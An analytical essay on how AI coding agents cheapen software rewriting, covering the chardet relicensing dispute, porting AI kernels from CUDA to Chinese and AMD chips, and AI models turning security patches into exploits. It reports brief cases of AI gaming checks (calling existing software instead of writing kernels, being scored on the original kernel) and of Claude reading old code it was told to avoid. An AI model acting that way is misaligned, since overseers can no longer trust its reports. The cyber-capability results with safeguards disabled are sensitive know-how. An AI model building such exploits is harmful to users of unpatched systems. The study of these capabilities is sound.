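Copyleft licenses are open-source licenses that let anyone use and change a program but require people who distribute a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. They were effective in large part because writing a substitute program was expensive.

A 2026 dispute over chardet, a library that detects a text file's character encoding, shows what can happen when rewriting software takes less work. Python programmers download chardet more than 130 million times a month. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft license. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, wanted it to become part of Python's standard library, but the LGPL ruled that out. On March 2, according to *The Chardet Controversy* by the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, Blanchard released a complete rewrite under the MIT license, which lets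 companies use code in closed products. The rewrite took five days with Claude, and Blanchard estimates in *chardet rewrite controversy* that writing it alone would have taken him months at best.

Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the license. He argued that they knew the original too well to call the new version independent, and that using a code generator gave them no extra rights (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). Companies that want to copy a program's behavior safely often use a "clean room", in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code builds from it.

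Blanchard concedes that the rewrite only approximated a clean room. He knew the old code, and Claude had been trained on it. He told Claude not to look at the old code, but according to his logs it read several old files, some at his request. The most serious case was a 567-line file that Claude read after writing the main detection engine.

Blanchard argues that the finished program matters more than the process. The old version ran dozens of detectors side by side, while the new one passes text through a sequence of 12 stages. A plagiarism checker found an average similarity of 0.04 percent between the new version and the one before it, with a maximum of 1.3 percent. The average is weak evidence by itself, because version 6 averaged only 3.3 percent similarity to version 5.2 despite keeping the old detection code unchanged. Blanchard agrees that version 6 was still covered by the LGPL.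 The maximum is more informative, because it was 80 percent between those two versions.

Corbet points out that low similarity doesn't prove the rewrite is independent either. A translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, yet most people would still call it a derived work, which needs the original author's permission. Blanchard's best reply is that the rewrite has a new design, since a straight translation would have kept the old one.

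US courts compare programs after setting aside ideas, standard techniques and anything the task dictates. Blanchard argues that nothing protected is left to compare, and cites *Sony v. Connectix*, in which a company copied Sony's code during development but won because its final product contained none of it. Willison quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL and also saw no basis for requiring the LGPL here. But none of the cases Blanchard cites involved AI, and no court has ruled on a rewrite like this one. Blanchard later adopted a license that gives up almost all control, which avoids the question of whether anyone can own the copyright in code that an AI wrote. A company that wanted to sell its rewrite under a restrictive license couldn't avoid that question so easily.

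Part of the anger was about the name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that publishing the rewrite as chardet was the mistake, because it automatically moved existing users to the new license. A rewrite under a new name would have had to persuade them to switch, and AI helps much less with that than with writing the code.

Copyleft still binds people who copy the code or translate it closely, but Blanchard himself says that easier rewriting is disruptive to copyleft as a means of enforcement. If courts accept his argument, the license will mostly bind people who don't think a rewrite is worth a few days' work.

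Some developers have responded by choosing stricter licenses. Asahi Linux, which lets people run Linux on recent Apple computers, moved from the MIT license to a copyleft one in November 2026. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes the project's complaint that others had copied unfinished code or had AI rewrite it to hide where it came from. The change should help against copying and superficial rewriting, but not against a new design. It also makes the code harder to use in OpenBSD, another operating system whose Apple support depends on Asahi's work.

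As another response, the developer who writes jmmv.dev suggests keeping a project's tests secret, because agents need them to stay on track. That would make a rewrite harder, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent with the public source code could recreate many of the tests. Honest contributors would also lose access to the tests.

### Leaving a supplier

Easier rewriting also affects commercial software. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, discusses ArtCraft, a free set of programs that a developer reportedly built with Claude Opus 5.5 to replace seven Adobe products. Its image editor uses Adobe's published specification for Photoshop files, which should make it easier for customers to keep using their old work. It isn't clear how much of the code Claude wrote, or whether the developer's claim to have used a clean room would hold up. Copyright still forbids copying Adobe's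 code, so Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* (2026) goes too far in describing such projects as the end of copyright for all software.

A supplier can overcharge a customer by roughly as much as it would cost the customer to leave. Suppose leaving costs $1 million: $800,000 for rewriting connected programs and $200,000 for moving data and retraining staff. If agents cut the rewriting cost to a tenth, leaving costs $280,000, and the supplier loses most of its power to overcharge. If rewriting had been only $200,000 of the total, the same cut would still leave a cost of $820,000. An assessor therefore needs to know how much of the cost of leaving comes from rewriting code.

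Governments sometimes exert pressure through suppliers, for example by ordering a software company to stop serving a customer abroad. The threat is strongest when a replacement would take years. If the customer can build an adequate one in weeks, the order may cause only a brief disruption, and the supplier will have lost the customer for good. Such orders work better for services that run on the supplier's own computers, because access can end at once and the customer may not have a copy of its data. If a customer loses its supply of AI chips, it has to move its software to a different chip and also make it run fast enough to be worth using.

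The same change is good for most customers. Willison quotes software developer Mitchell Hashimoto's observation on the Bun project that programming languages used to lock in their users but increasingly don't. A company that can switch languages cheaply can also move away from an unsafe language. Wallach expects that automatic, high-quality translation from C to Rust would permanently improve security at minimal cost and make programs cheaper to maintain.

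## Moving AI software from Nvidia to other chips

When a company loses its supply of Nvidia chips, AI agents can do much of the work of moving its software to other chips, but they can't supply those chips. How much agents weaken US export controls therefore depends on how much the controls relied on the difficulty of moving software and how much on the difficulty of getting other chips.

### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

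Most people who build AI models never program a chip directly. They write in a framework such as PyTorch, where one line of code might multiply two large tables of numbers. To carry out that line, the framework runs a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on an AI chip. With a poor kernel, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle waiting for numbers from memory, and the operation can take many times longer than it should. A fast kernel must be closely tailored to its chip, and few programmers can write one.

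CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for writing and running kernels. It comes with libraries of finished kernels, and Nvidia keeps the source code of some of them secret. vLLM, an open-source program that companies use to serve models to their customers, has its own CUDA kernels for the steps that most affect its speed. A developer can therefore depend on CUDA without writing any CUDA code. AMD's equivalent is ROCm, and Huawei's is CANN, which runs on its Ascend chips. CUDA kernels have to be changed to run on either platform, and a kernel that runs after a few changes may still be slow.

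The work also has to be repeated as new models and chips come out. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *CANN Bench*, a paper from Huawei, that each new family of models brings operations that need new kernels, and that people writing kernels by hand can't keep up. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) point out in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an article in the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that AMD's latest AI chip, the MI455X, uses a different instruction set from its predecessor, the MI355X, so programmers need separate kernels for the two. Nvidia has an advantage in keeping up with this work because it employs far more software engineers than AMD.

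So CUDA lock-in is mainly a matter of engineering effort and scarce expertise.

### Two effects of the export controls

Besides limiting China's computing power, the controls leave Chinese firms with a latent constraint, the cost of moving their software off CUDA.

The two effects are connected, because bad software wastes good hardware. Roughly:

*useful computing power* = *number of chips* × *peak speed of each chip* × *share of that speed the software achieves*

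Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese firm has 10,000 domestic chips, each with half the peak speed of an Nvidia chip it can't buy. Nvidia's software achieves 40 percent of peak speed, and the firm's software achieves 20 percent. The firm then gets as much work done as it would with 2,500 Nvidia chips. If agents improve its kernels until they are as good as Nvidia's, that doubles to 5,000. Any further gain would require more chips, faster chips, or software better than Nvidia's.

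Agents can therefore weaken the controls by making it cheaper for the firm to switch chips and by helping it use a larger share of a chip's speed. Tests of the kernels that agents write provide evidence on both effects.

### Common operations on six platforms

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could write kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on six platforms. One platform was Nvidia's, three came from the Chinese chipmakers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two were left unnamed for commercial reasons. The agents wrote every kernel in Triton, a language designed to work on many kinds of chip, and had 30 minutes for each operation. A kernel counted as correct only if it gave the right answer in every test case and passed checks against cheating, such as calling a ready-made version of the operation.

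The table compares Claude Code, which ran the model Claude Opus 4.6, with AutoKernel, an agent specialized in kernels that ran the Chinese model GLM-5.0. A speed of 1 means the agent's correct kernels ran as fast as the platform's existing version of the same operation.

| Platform | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed | AutoKernel: correct | AutoKernel: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
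| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

Claude Code was correct on 83 to 96 percent of the operations on every platform. AutoKernel fell from 87 percent on Nvidia to 25 percent on Iluvatar's chip, so an agent that does well on Nvidia can do badly on another platform. Each average speed covers only the operations that the agent got right, so AutoKernel's speed of 1.01 on Iluvatar's chip describes only a quarter of the operations.

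On Platform A, Claude Code's kernels were usually correct but ran at 0.18 times the speed of the platform's own software. A company that used them to serve customers would need more than five times as many chips for those operations. Both speeds are for Platform A, so they don't show how the chip compares with Nvidia's.

The choice of agent also affected speed. AKO4all, another specialized agent, used the same Opus 4.6 model and was correct on 80 to 91 percent of the operations. Its kernels matched or slightly beat the speed of the existing versions on five platforms, but reached only 0.30 times that speed on Platform A. AKO4all keeps looking for a faster kernel after it has found a correct one, which uses more tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). In a larger test on Nvidia chips alone, it used 3.4 times as many tokens as Claude Code.

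Zang and colleagues also measured the extra tokens and time Claude Code needed on non-Nvidia platforms, which they call a "portability tax". The 110 operations took 84 million tokens and 9 hours on Nvidia. On Platform A they took 173 million tokens and 18 hours, about twice as much of each. Across the five non-Nvidia platforms, the ratios to Nvidia ranged from 1.27 to 2.06 for tokens and from 1.67 to 2.00 for time.

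The 100 percent tax applies to a small amount of time and money. The average operation took about 5 minutes on Nvidia and 10 on Platform A. The whole study used more than 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, or roughly $1.30 per million tokens. At that price, the extra 89 million tokens on Platform A would cost about $120. Opus 4.6 probably costs more than the study's average, because the average includes cheaper models. Even at ten times the price, the extra tokens would cost about $1,200, the same as 12 hours of work by an engineer paid $100 an hour.

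The platforms' own software caused some of the failures. Moore Threads' compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed two sizes of integer. On Iluvatar's chip, missing features affected at least 10 of the 110 operations, and the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. A chipmaker can fix such faults once for all its customers, so moving software to these chips should get somewhat easier even if the agents don't improve.

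But the six-platform test used relatively easy operations. On Nvidia chips, Claude Code solved only 68 percent of 50 specialized operations from vLLM, compared with 92 percent of the PyTorch operations. Four combinations of agent and model all failed on the same 13 of those 50, including some that large current models depend on. A company porting a modern model would need many of these harder kernels, and the study doesn't report how well agents write them for Chinese chips.

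Most of the figures also come from a single run, so small differences between platforms mean little. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, so the failures in particular may be out of date.

### Operations that use the most computing time

A correct kernel may still be too slow to use. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba tested this in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* They recorded the work of the company's clusters, with more than 10,000 chips, as they served about 20 models, and built a benchmark from 30 of the operations. Five of these took up about 64 percent of the computing time. The main score weights each operation by its share of that time, so an agent gains little by doing well on operations that use little of it.

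Six models then wrote kernels for a non-Nvidia chip whose maker the paper doesn't name. They had to use FlyDSL, a language almost absent from their training data. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both got more than 91 percent of the cases right, while the weakest model, GLM-5.1, got 46 percent.

The researchers compared each kernel's speed with the chip's theoretical limit, the fastest that its arithmetic units and memory would allow. GPT-5.5 had the best weighted score, at 10.7 percent of the limit. Alibaba's deployed kernels also fall short of the limit, so the agents' kernels were closer in speed to those than to the limit. On the median operation, Opus 4.7's kernels ran at 99 percent of the speed of the deployed ones, GPT-5.5's at 85 percent, and the other four models' at between 12 and 33 percent.

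Opus 4.7 nearly matched the deployed kernels on the median operation, but its weighted score was only 5.9 percent because it was weakest on some of the operations that take the most time. The median counts all operations equally. Its median kernel reached 21 percent of the hardware limit on operations limited by memory speed and about 1 percent on those limited by arithmetic. An assessor who saw only the median would conclude that agents had almost caught up with Alibaba's engineers.

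The correctness scores were also misleading. Qwen3.7-Max got 85 percent of the cases right, but kernels written in the required language accounted for only 44 percent of the running time. Much of the rest went to existing software that the model had called, like the coding agent that wrapped an old program instead of rewriting it. That shortcut works only on a chip that already has good software, which a firm with an unfamiliar chip lacks.

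Of the 683 failed cases, 257 were kernels that ran normally but returned wrong numbers. These failures take the most work for a user to catch, because the user has to compare the output with a trusted version to notice them.

Yang, Wang and colleagues think the models mostly lacked knowledge of how to optimize for the chip, so they built an agent with a library of 298 files of example kernels and 244 documents of advice, and had it repeatedly measure and revise its work. In a small case study of two attention operations, the agent's kernels outperformed the hand-tuned versions of both. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, was the largest single use of computing time on Alibaba's chips. Alibaba built both the agent and the test, and the test covered only two operations rather than a whole system. Still, the result suggests that experts can write down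 part of what they know about a chip and that an agent can then use it. If so, a shortage of kernel engineers will protect Nvidia less each time someone improves the library.

### Huawei's chips

Neither of these two studies names Huawei's Ascend chips, the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's in China. Huawei created CANN Bench to test agents on them. Its 53 operations range from simple arithmetic to the complicated fused operations inside large models, with 1,060 public test cases for the Ascend 910B2. Half of the score is for speed, 30 percent for correctness and 20 percent for code that compiles. An agent whose kernels are always correct and exactly as fast as the existing software scores 75 out of 100.

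Gao and colleagues describe the benchmark but report no agent scores, so it doesn't yet show how well agents write Ascend kernels. They do cite other groups' results. EvoKernel, a system that lets a model draw on its earlier attempts, raised the share of correct kernels from 11 to 83 percent on one set of tasks. On another set, extra training raised the share of kernels that compiled from zero to 95.5 percent when the model had ten tries. AscendOptimizer made 127 existing Ascend operations 1.19 times faster on average.

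The low starting points show that models can do badly on Ascend without help, but the large gains suggest that this is temporary. However, each group chose its own tasks, and even if a model writes 83 percent of the kernels correctly, people still have to write or repair the rest. If one of those is the attention kernel, the model being moved to Ascend won't run.

### Reports from companies

Benchmarks test kernels one at a time, but a company needs a complete model to work. Some reports of complete ports give much stronger evidence than others.

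One of the best-known examples is also the weakest evidence. A Reddit user said that Claude Code had ported an entire CUDA backend, the part of a program that sends work to the chip, to AMD's ROCm in 30 minutes. This is one person's account of one program. Zuhair, who covered the story for the hardware news site Wccftech, thought this might work for simple kernels but not for complex ones. AMD has also spent years making ROCm resemble CUDA, so porting the same backend to a less similar platform could take much longer.

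AMD (2026) says that Hyperloom, its system of agents for speeding up models, does in hours what used to take specialists weeks. It also reports that its new software runs three large models an average of 3.3 times faster than the older ROCm 7 on the same eight chips. Agents account for only part of that speedup, because the new software also includes newer versions of other programs, some of which people had improved over several months.

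Shan and colleagues' account of their own use of agents is more convincing because they also criticize AMD at length. Their benchmark project has the equivalent of two and a half engineers. Using agents that start a model, read the error messages and propose repairs, with people still guiding them, the team got new models running on AMD and Nvidia chips on the day of release and contributed several fixes to the public software. They say this would have been impossible three to six months earlier. They also found that a good part of the engineering in AMD's own agent tools goes into preventing cheating. At one point AMD's kernel-writing agent was being scored on the original kernel instead of the one it had written.

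At an AMD conference in July 2026, Anthropic co-founder and head of computing Tom Brown described moving Claude to AMD's MI355X chips. Anthropic had expected a big project. But according to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, a Chinese report on the event, one engineer set Claude to work on a single rack of AMD-supplied machines and left it running over the weekend. By Monday the team had a chart showing that the model's speed on the new chips had kept rising.

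Anthropic said later, in November, that Claude Mythos Preview had cut the time needed to adopt the MI355X from as much as 12 months to about three days, and had written almost all the kernels by itself (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). These figures may describe the same weekend's work. The three days cover prompt processing for one model, the stage in which a model reads its input, but not writing the answer, which places different demands on the chip. Twelve months was also the upper end of the old range, so comparing it with three days exaggerates the typical saving.

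AMD and Anthropic both benefit from the story of the weekend port. When AMD announced in July that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its chips, it also promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The announcement doesn't mention the port, but it says Anthropic was already using MI355X chips. An order of up to 2 gigawatts is some evidence that Anthropic considers the software problem manageable. The order is for the newer MI455X, though, so part of the kernel work has to be redone.

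For export controls, the most relevant report is from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said that the Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported this in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Live traffic is a harder test than a benchmark because customers notice wrong answers and delays. However, "substantial" is vague, and DeepSeek's success doesn't show how much of the porting was done by agents rather than its own engineers.

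That hardly matters for other Chinese firms, because they can start from DeepSeek's published code instead of repeating the work. Every firm used to face this difficulty separately, but now one capable firm can overcome it and the others only have to adapt the result. The other Chinese organizations in this field have been similarly open. Zang and colleagues, Alibaba and Huawei all published their benchmarks, and Alibaba also released its kernel-writing agent.

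A shortage of experts is also less of a barrier in China than it might seem. Shan and colleagues report that most of AMD's best software engineers work in Shanghai, and that a team in China built the system that lets AMD's chips share the work of running a large model. Chinese firms can hire from the same pool of engineers.

### From one kernel to a large training run

A working kernel is a small part of a working AI service. The largest models use many machines for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Some machines may process the prompt and others generate the answer, or each machine may hold a different part of the model, and the machines have to pass data to each other quickly. Some faults appear only when two features that work separately run together.

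AMD's chips have had this problem. Shan and colleagues tested DeepSeek's R1 model on a group of AMD machines with school-level math problems. The model normally solved more than 95 percent of them, but it solved almost none when another speed feature was turned on. AMD has since fixed that fault, but in July a smaller one still lowered the score from about 94 to 80 percent when the system handled one particular number of requests at once. Tests of individual kernels, or of the system under a different load, could easily have missed it.

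Shan and colleagues conclude that AMD has largely closed the software gap on single machines but still lags in inference across many machines. CUDA programmers have had public software for the main techniques since early 2024. The first public equivalent for AMD appeared about two years later, in January 2026, although AMD has supported more recent models much faster.

Agents are less help here because they need hardware to test on. An engineer used to need a few machines, but can now run dozens of agents, each of which needs chips for its own tests. AMD doesn't have enough of its own chips for its programmers. Shan and colleagues expected its programmers to get another 8,000 during 2026, but judged that AMD would still have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia gives its own developers. A Chinese firm with few chips has a similar problem because the chips it uses to test a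 port can't serve customers, so limits on hardware also slow the software work.

Training a large model is even harder. Thousands of chips may work on one model for weeks, so a rare fault that hardly matters in inference is likely to occur many times. A kernel that returns slightly wrong numbers during inference spoils some answers, but the company can replace the kernel. During training, the same error can alter the model itself, and the team may not notice until after weeks of computing. AMD reports that its new software trains models 2.4 times faster than ROCm 7, but it measured this on one machine with eight chips and fairly small models.

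None of the ports described here included a large training run. Anthropic's three-day port and DeepSeek's live traffic both involved inference. They suggest that software is no longer much of an obstacle to serving a model on other chips, at least for a well-funded company with good engineers. The evidence is too thin to say the same about training a leading model.

### What porting cannot supply

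Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, sees chip supply as the remaining limit. But software still seems to matter a good deal. One researcher estimated that switching away from Nvidia adds at least 50 percent to the time and cost, according to an August 2026 report.

Both could be right. Suppose a project would take six months and cost $10 million on Nvidia chips. If using other chips required 50 percent more of each, it would take nine months and cost $15 million. A small company might give up. A laboratory with strong finances or government support would probably go ahead, especially if it couldn't buy the Nvidia chips anyway. Liang runs a laboratory that has already done much of the work, so the switch looks like a smaller obstacle to him than it would to a firm that is just starting.

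If agents cut the added time and expense to a tenth, the same project would take just over six months and cost $10.5 million. Hardly anyone would abandon it because of the software, but a lack of chips to run it on would still stop them. The export controls' limits on chip supply don't depend on CUDA.

A comparison of two data centers shows the size of that remaining barrier. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work, which China can tolerate because it has plenty of electricity. But plentiful electricity doesn't make up for Huawei producing far fewer chips than Nvidia.

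Better software would narrow the gap only a little. Suppose programs at Horinger achieve half the share of peak speed that programs at Colossus 2 do. Horinger would then do about 3.5 percent as much useful work as Colossus 2, and perfect porting would raise that to 7 percent. To close the whole gap, programs at Horinger would have to achieve 14 times the share of peak speed that programs at Colossus 2 do. That is impossible if programs at Colossus 2 achieve even a tenth of peak speed, because the Huawei chips would have to run faster than their maximum.

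The comparison covers one site in each country, so it doesn't measure China's total computing power. The comparison also matters more for training than for inference, because a company can serve customers from many small data centers, but a very large training run is much easier with the chips close together. Chinese firms also have other hardware, including the Nvidia H20 chips in Alibaba's clusters, and can rent computing abroad.

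Most of the effect that people expected from the export controls therefore still comes from the limit on chips, while the need to switch software looks more like a delay. The delay was never the same for everyone, and it gets shorter whenever a stronger model appears or a firm publishes its code. The assumption that Chinese laboratories need years to leave CUDA is probably out of date for inference. Predicting that they will have too few chips requires different evidence, such as how many chips Huawei can make and how many Nvidia chips reach China by other routes.

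Easier porting also weakens an argument against the export controls. Some critics say that the United States should sell more chips to China because Chinese developers would stay dependent on CUDA, giving Nvidia, and perhaps Washington, leverage over them. That leverage is weaker if the developers can move their software off CUDA within weeks. They could buy Nvidia's chips for the computing power and still switch to Huawei's when enough of those became available.

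Outside China, the same change mostly helps Nvidia's customers. An AI company that can move to AMD's chips in days can bargain over Nvidia's prices, and a shortage at one supplier is less likely to stop its work. In explaining the AMD deal, Brown said that a range of hardware lets Anthropic match each job to the chip that suits it.

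## Building exploits from published security patches

An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what it should not. People who can build exploits are scarce, as are engineers who can write fast kernels. Software companies have relied on the scarcity of exploit builders every time they published a security fix.

### Why publishing a fix was tolerable

A software company can't send a patch to all its customers without attackers getting it too, and attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. The flaw is then an N-day, meaning it is public but some machines still lack the patch. The time between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap. It often lasts weeks or months because administrators have to test the update and find a time to restart the machines.

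The gap was tolerable because building an exploit from a fix usually took weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. A company that patched within a month was therefore ahead of the attackers in most of those cases.

These delays reflect more than the difficulty of building an exploit, because attackers may also wait or work on something else. For example, the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, but its makers used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Skilled specialists could probably work faster than the historical delays suggest, but there were too few of them to attack most flaws.

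### Anthropic's N-day study

Xiao and colleagues gave Claude models 18 recent security patches for Firefox and 21 for Windows. Each model had three tries at each patch. It first had to write a proof of concept that crashes the unpatched software, showing that the model has found the flaw. It then had to build an exploit that takes control. Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code.

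| Result | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: proofs of concept | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: proofs of concept | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows: full exploits | 8 | 0 |

Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The model produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. On Windows, it wrote the first proof of concept in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200. The eight full Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. At $100 an hour, a specialist who needed four 40-hour weeks to write one exploit would charge $16,000, slightly more than the model's eight cost.

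The times are the fastest of three tries for each patch, and they apply only if an attacker works on all the patches at once. Running the tries one after another would take much longer, but anyone who can pay for more copies of the agent can easily run them in parallel.

The weaker models could often find a flaw but seldom exploit it. Opus 4.5 wrote proofs of concept for only 2 of the Firefox patches. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each built one Firefox exploit. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed Windows through 13 of the 21 flaws, but only Mythos Preview completed a Windows exploit. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. Given 50 tries at each Firefox patch, it wrote a proof of concept every time for 7 of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

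Even Mythos Preview failed to exploit 10 of the Firefox flaws and 13 of the Windows flaws. Defenders still have to patch every flaw, because an attacker may need only one working exploit.

Several conditions made the models' work easier than a real attack. Anthropic turned off the safeguards meant to make its models refuse such requests. The Firefox test used one component of the browser on its own. All 21 Windows flaws let someone who can already run programs on a machine gain full control of it, so they don't help an outsider get in. The researchers also built the test system and prepared the files. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator could now do this work "with no specialized expertise". Their study shows that the model can supply most of the skill, but they didn't test whether a novice could supply the rest.

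Even so, these times are much shorter than patching schedules. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating companies' computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of devices and forces a restart on day 11. An attacker who needs a month to build an exploit would find those machines already patched, but one who needs half a day has more than ten days to attack the slowest of them. This matters for any rule that sets a patch deadline, such as the US directive for federal agencies.

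Mozilla puts Firefox fixes into its public source code before it ships them to users. For the patches in the study, the median wait was 19 days, and even careful users can't install a fix during that time. Mythos Preview's first exploit would have been ready 18 days before Mozilla released the corrected version.

Microsoft also rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which helps administrators decide which patches can wait. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept for 13 of those and a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. A crash is far from an exploit, so the ratings weren't necessarily wrong. But they reflect what human specialists find difficult, which may differ from what is difficult for an agent.

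### Larger tests with known flaws

Thirty-nine patches are a small sample, but CyberGym, an academic benchmark, tests agents on a much larger collection of known flaws. The agents mainly have to reproduce each flaw from a description and the unpatched code. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the leading models succeeded on less than 20 percent at the beginning of 2025 and on more than 85 percent in 2026. Reproducing a flaw means triggering it, so this result is comparable to the proofs of concept in Xiao and colleagues' study, not to the exploits.

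Exploits still fail more often, at least for new flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the Italian consultancy noze, gives OpenAI's own results for that model. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but 39 percent on a version OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. It scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark.

The 39 percent is the better guide to the patch gap, because an attacker rushing to use a new patch can't rely on the model having read about the flaw in training. The model failed on the other 61 percent of the recent flaws. Mythos Preview failed on a similar share of the Windows exploits, 62 percent, but the two tests are too different for one to confirm the other.

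### A whole network

An exploit is only one part of an attack. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results that cover more of the attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier test, on a small, weakly defended network.

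*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test, called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target part of the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

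Besides reusing known methods, the models ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks. The ability to improvise was supposed to help separate human experts from software.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the test's limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automatic protection software ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had no patches from September onward. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

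The lack of anyone to respond is probably the most important of these. A median run needed 15 hours, so a security team that noticed the intrusion in the third hour could cut off the affected machines before the attack was finished. The result is also weak evidence about networks that depend on cloud services, as most companies' networks now do. In other ways real companies may be easier to attack, because they have old machines that everyone has forgotten and employees who make mistakes, and Zero Energy had neither. AISI adds that a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

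### What attackers have done so far

If agents were already helping attackers on a large scale, attacks should start sooner after a patch and affect more flaws. Attacks do appear to start much sooner. Mandiant's annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), estimates a mean time-to-exploit of minus seven days. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

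The average time from a patch's release to the first attack can be negative, because an attack 70 days before the patch counts as minus 70 days. Suppose attackers first exploited two flaws 70 and 20 days before their patches, and three others 5, 10 and 40 days after. The mean is minus seven days, even though attackers exploited most of the flaws after the patch and the median is five days after it. If investigators then found that the earliest attack had begun 35 days sooner, the mean would fall to minus 14 without any attacker working faster.

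The average is negative because of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a fix exists. Attackers can't build these exploits from a patch, because there isn't one yet. A negative average is therefore mostly evidence that attackers are using more zero-days, or that investigators are noticing more of them, and it can hide what is happening in the patch gap.

It also can't isolate the effect of AI. The report's figures come from Mandiant's investigations in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most intrusions still came from basic human and organizational failures. He does describe attackers using AI in other ways, for example in malware that queries a language model while it runs.

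*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports more recent figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. However, the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days stayed at about 200, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent. Most of the speedup therefore seems to involve flaws that attackers took more than a month to use. If many attackers were turning patches into exploits within hours, the change should appear in the first month.

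Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, cites a figure from another company, Rapid7, that suggests the opposite. Security companies have different customers and track different flaws, so their figures can't be combined into a single trend. Comparing each company's figure with its own earlier ones is safer.

The number of published flaws has grown much faster. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by November 13, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

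If the exploited share stays at 1.4 percent while the number of published flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400. However, Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year while additions to the US government's catalog of exploited flaws rose only 37 percent. By these figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. But the catalog misses some attacks, and some flaws from 2026 are so new that attackers may still exploit them.

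Neither version of the share measures the patch gap, because a flaw counts once whether the attacker needed an hour or a month to build the exploit. Counts from the day of a patch's release are even less informative. Hinton cites one that Cisco's security researchers at Talos published the day Microsoft released its October patches, before anyone had time to build an exploit from them. Talos found that attackers had already exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws in the release.

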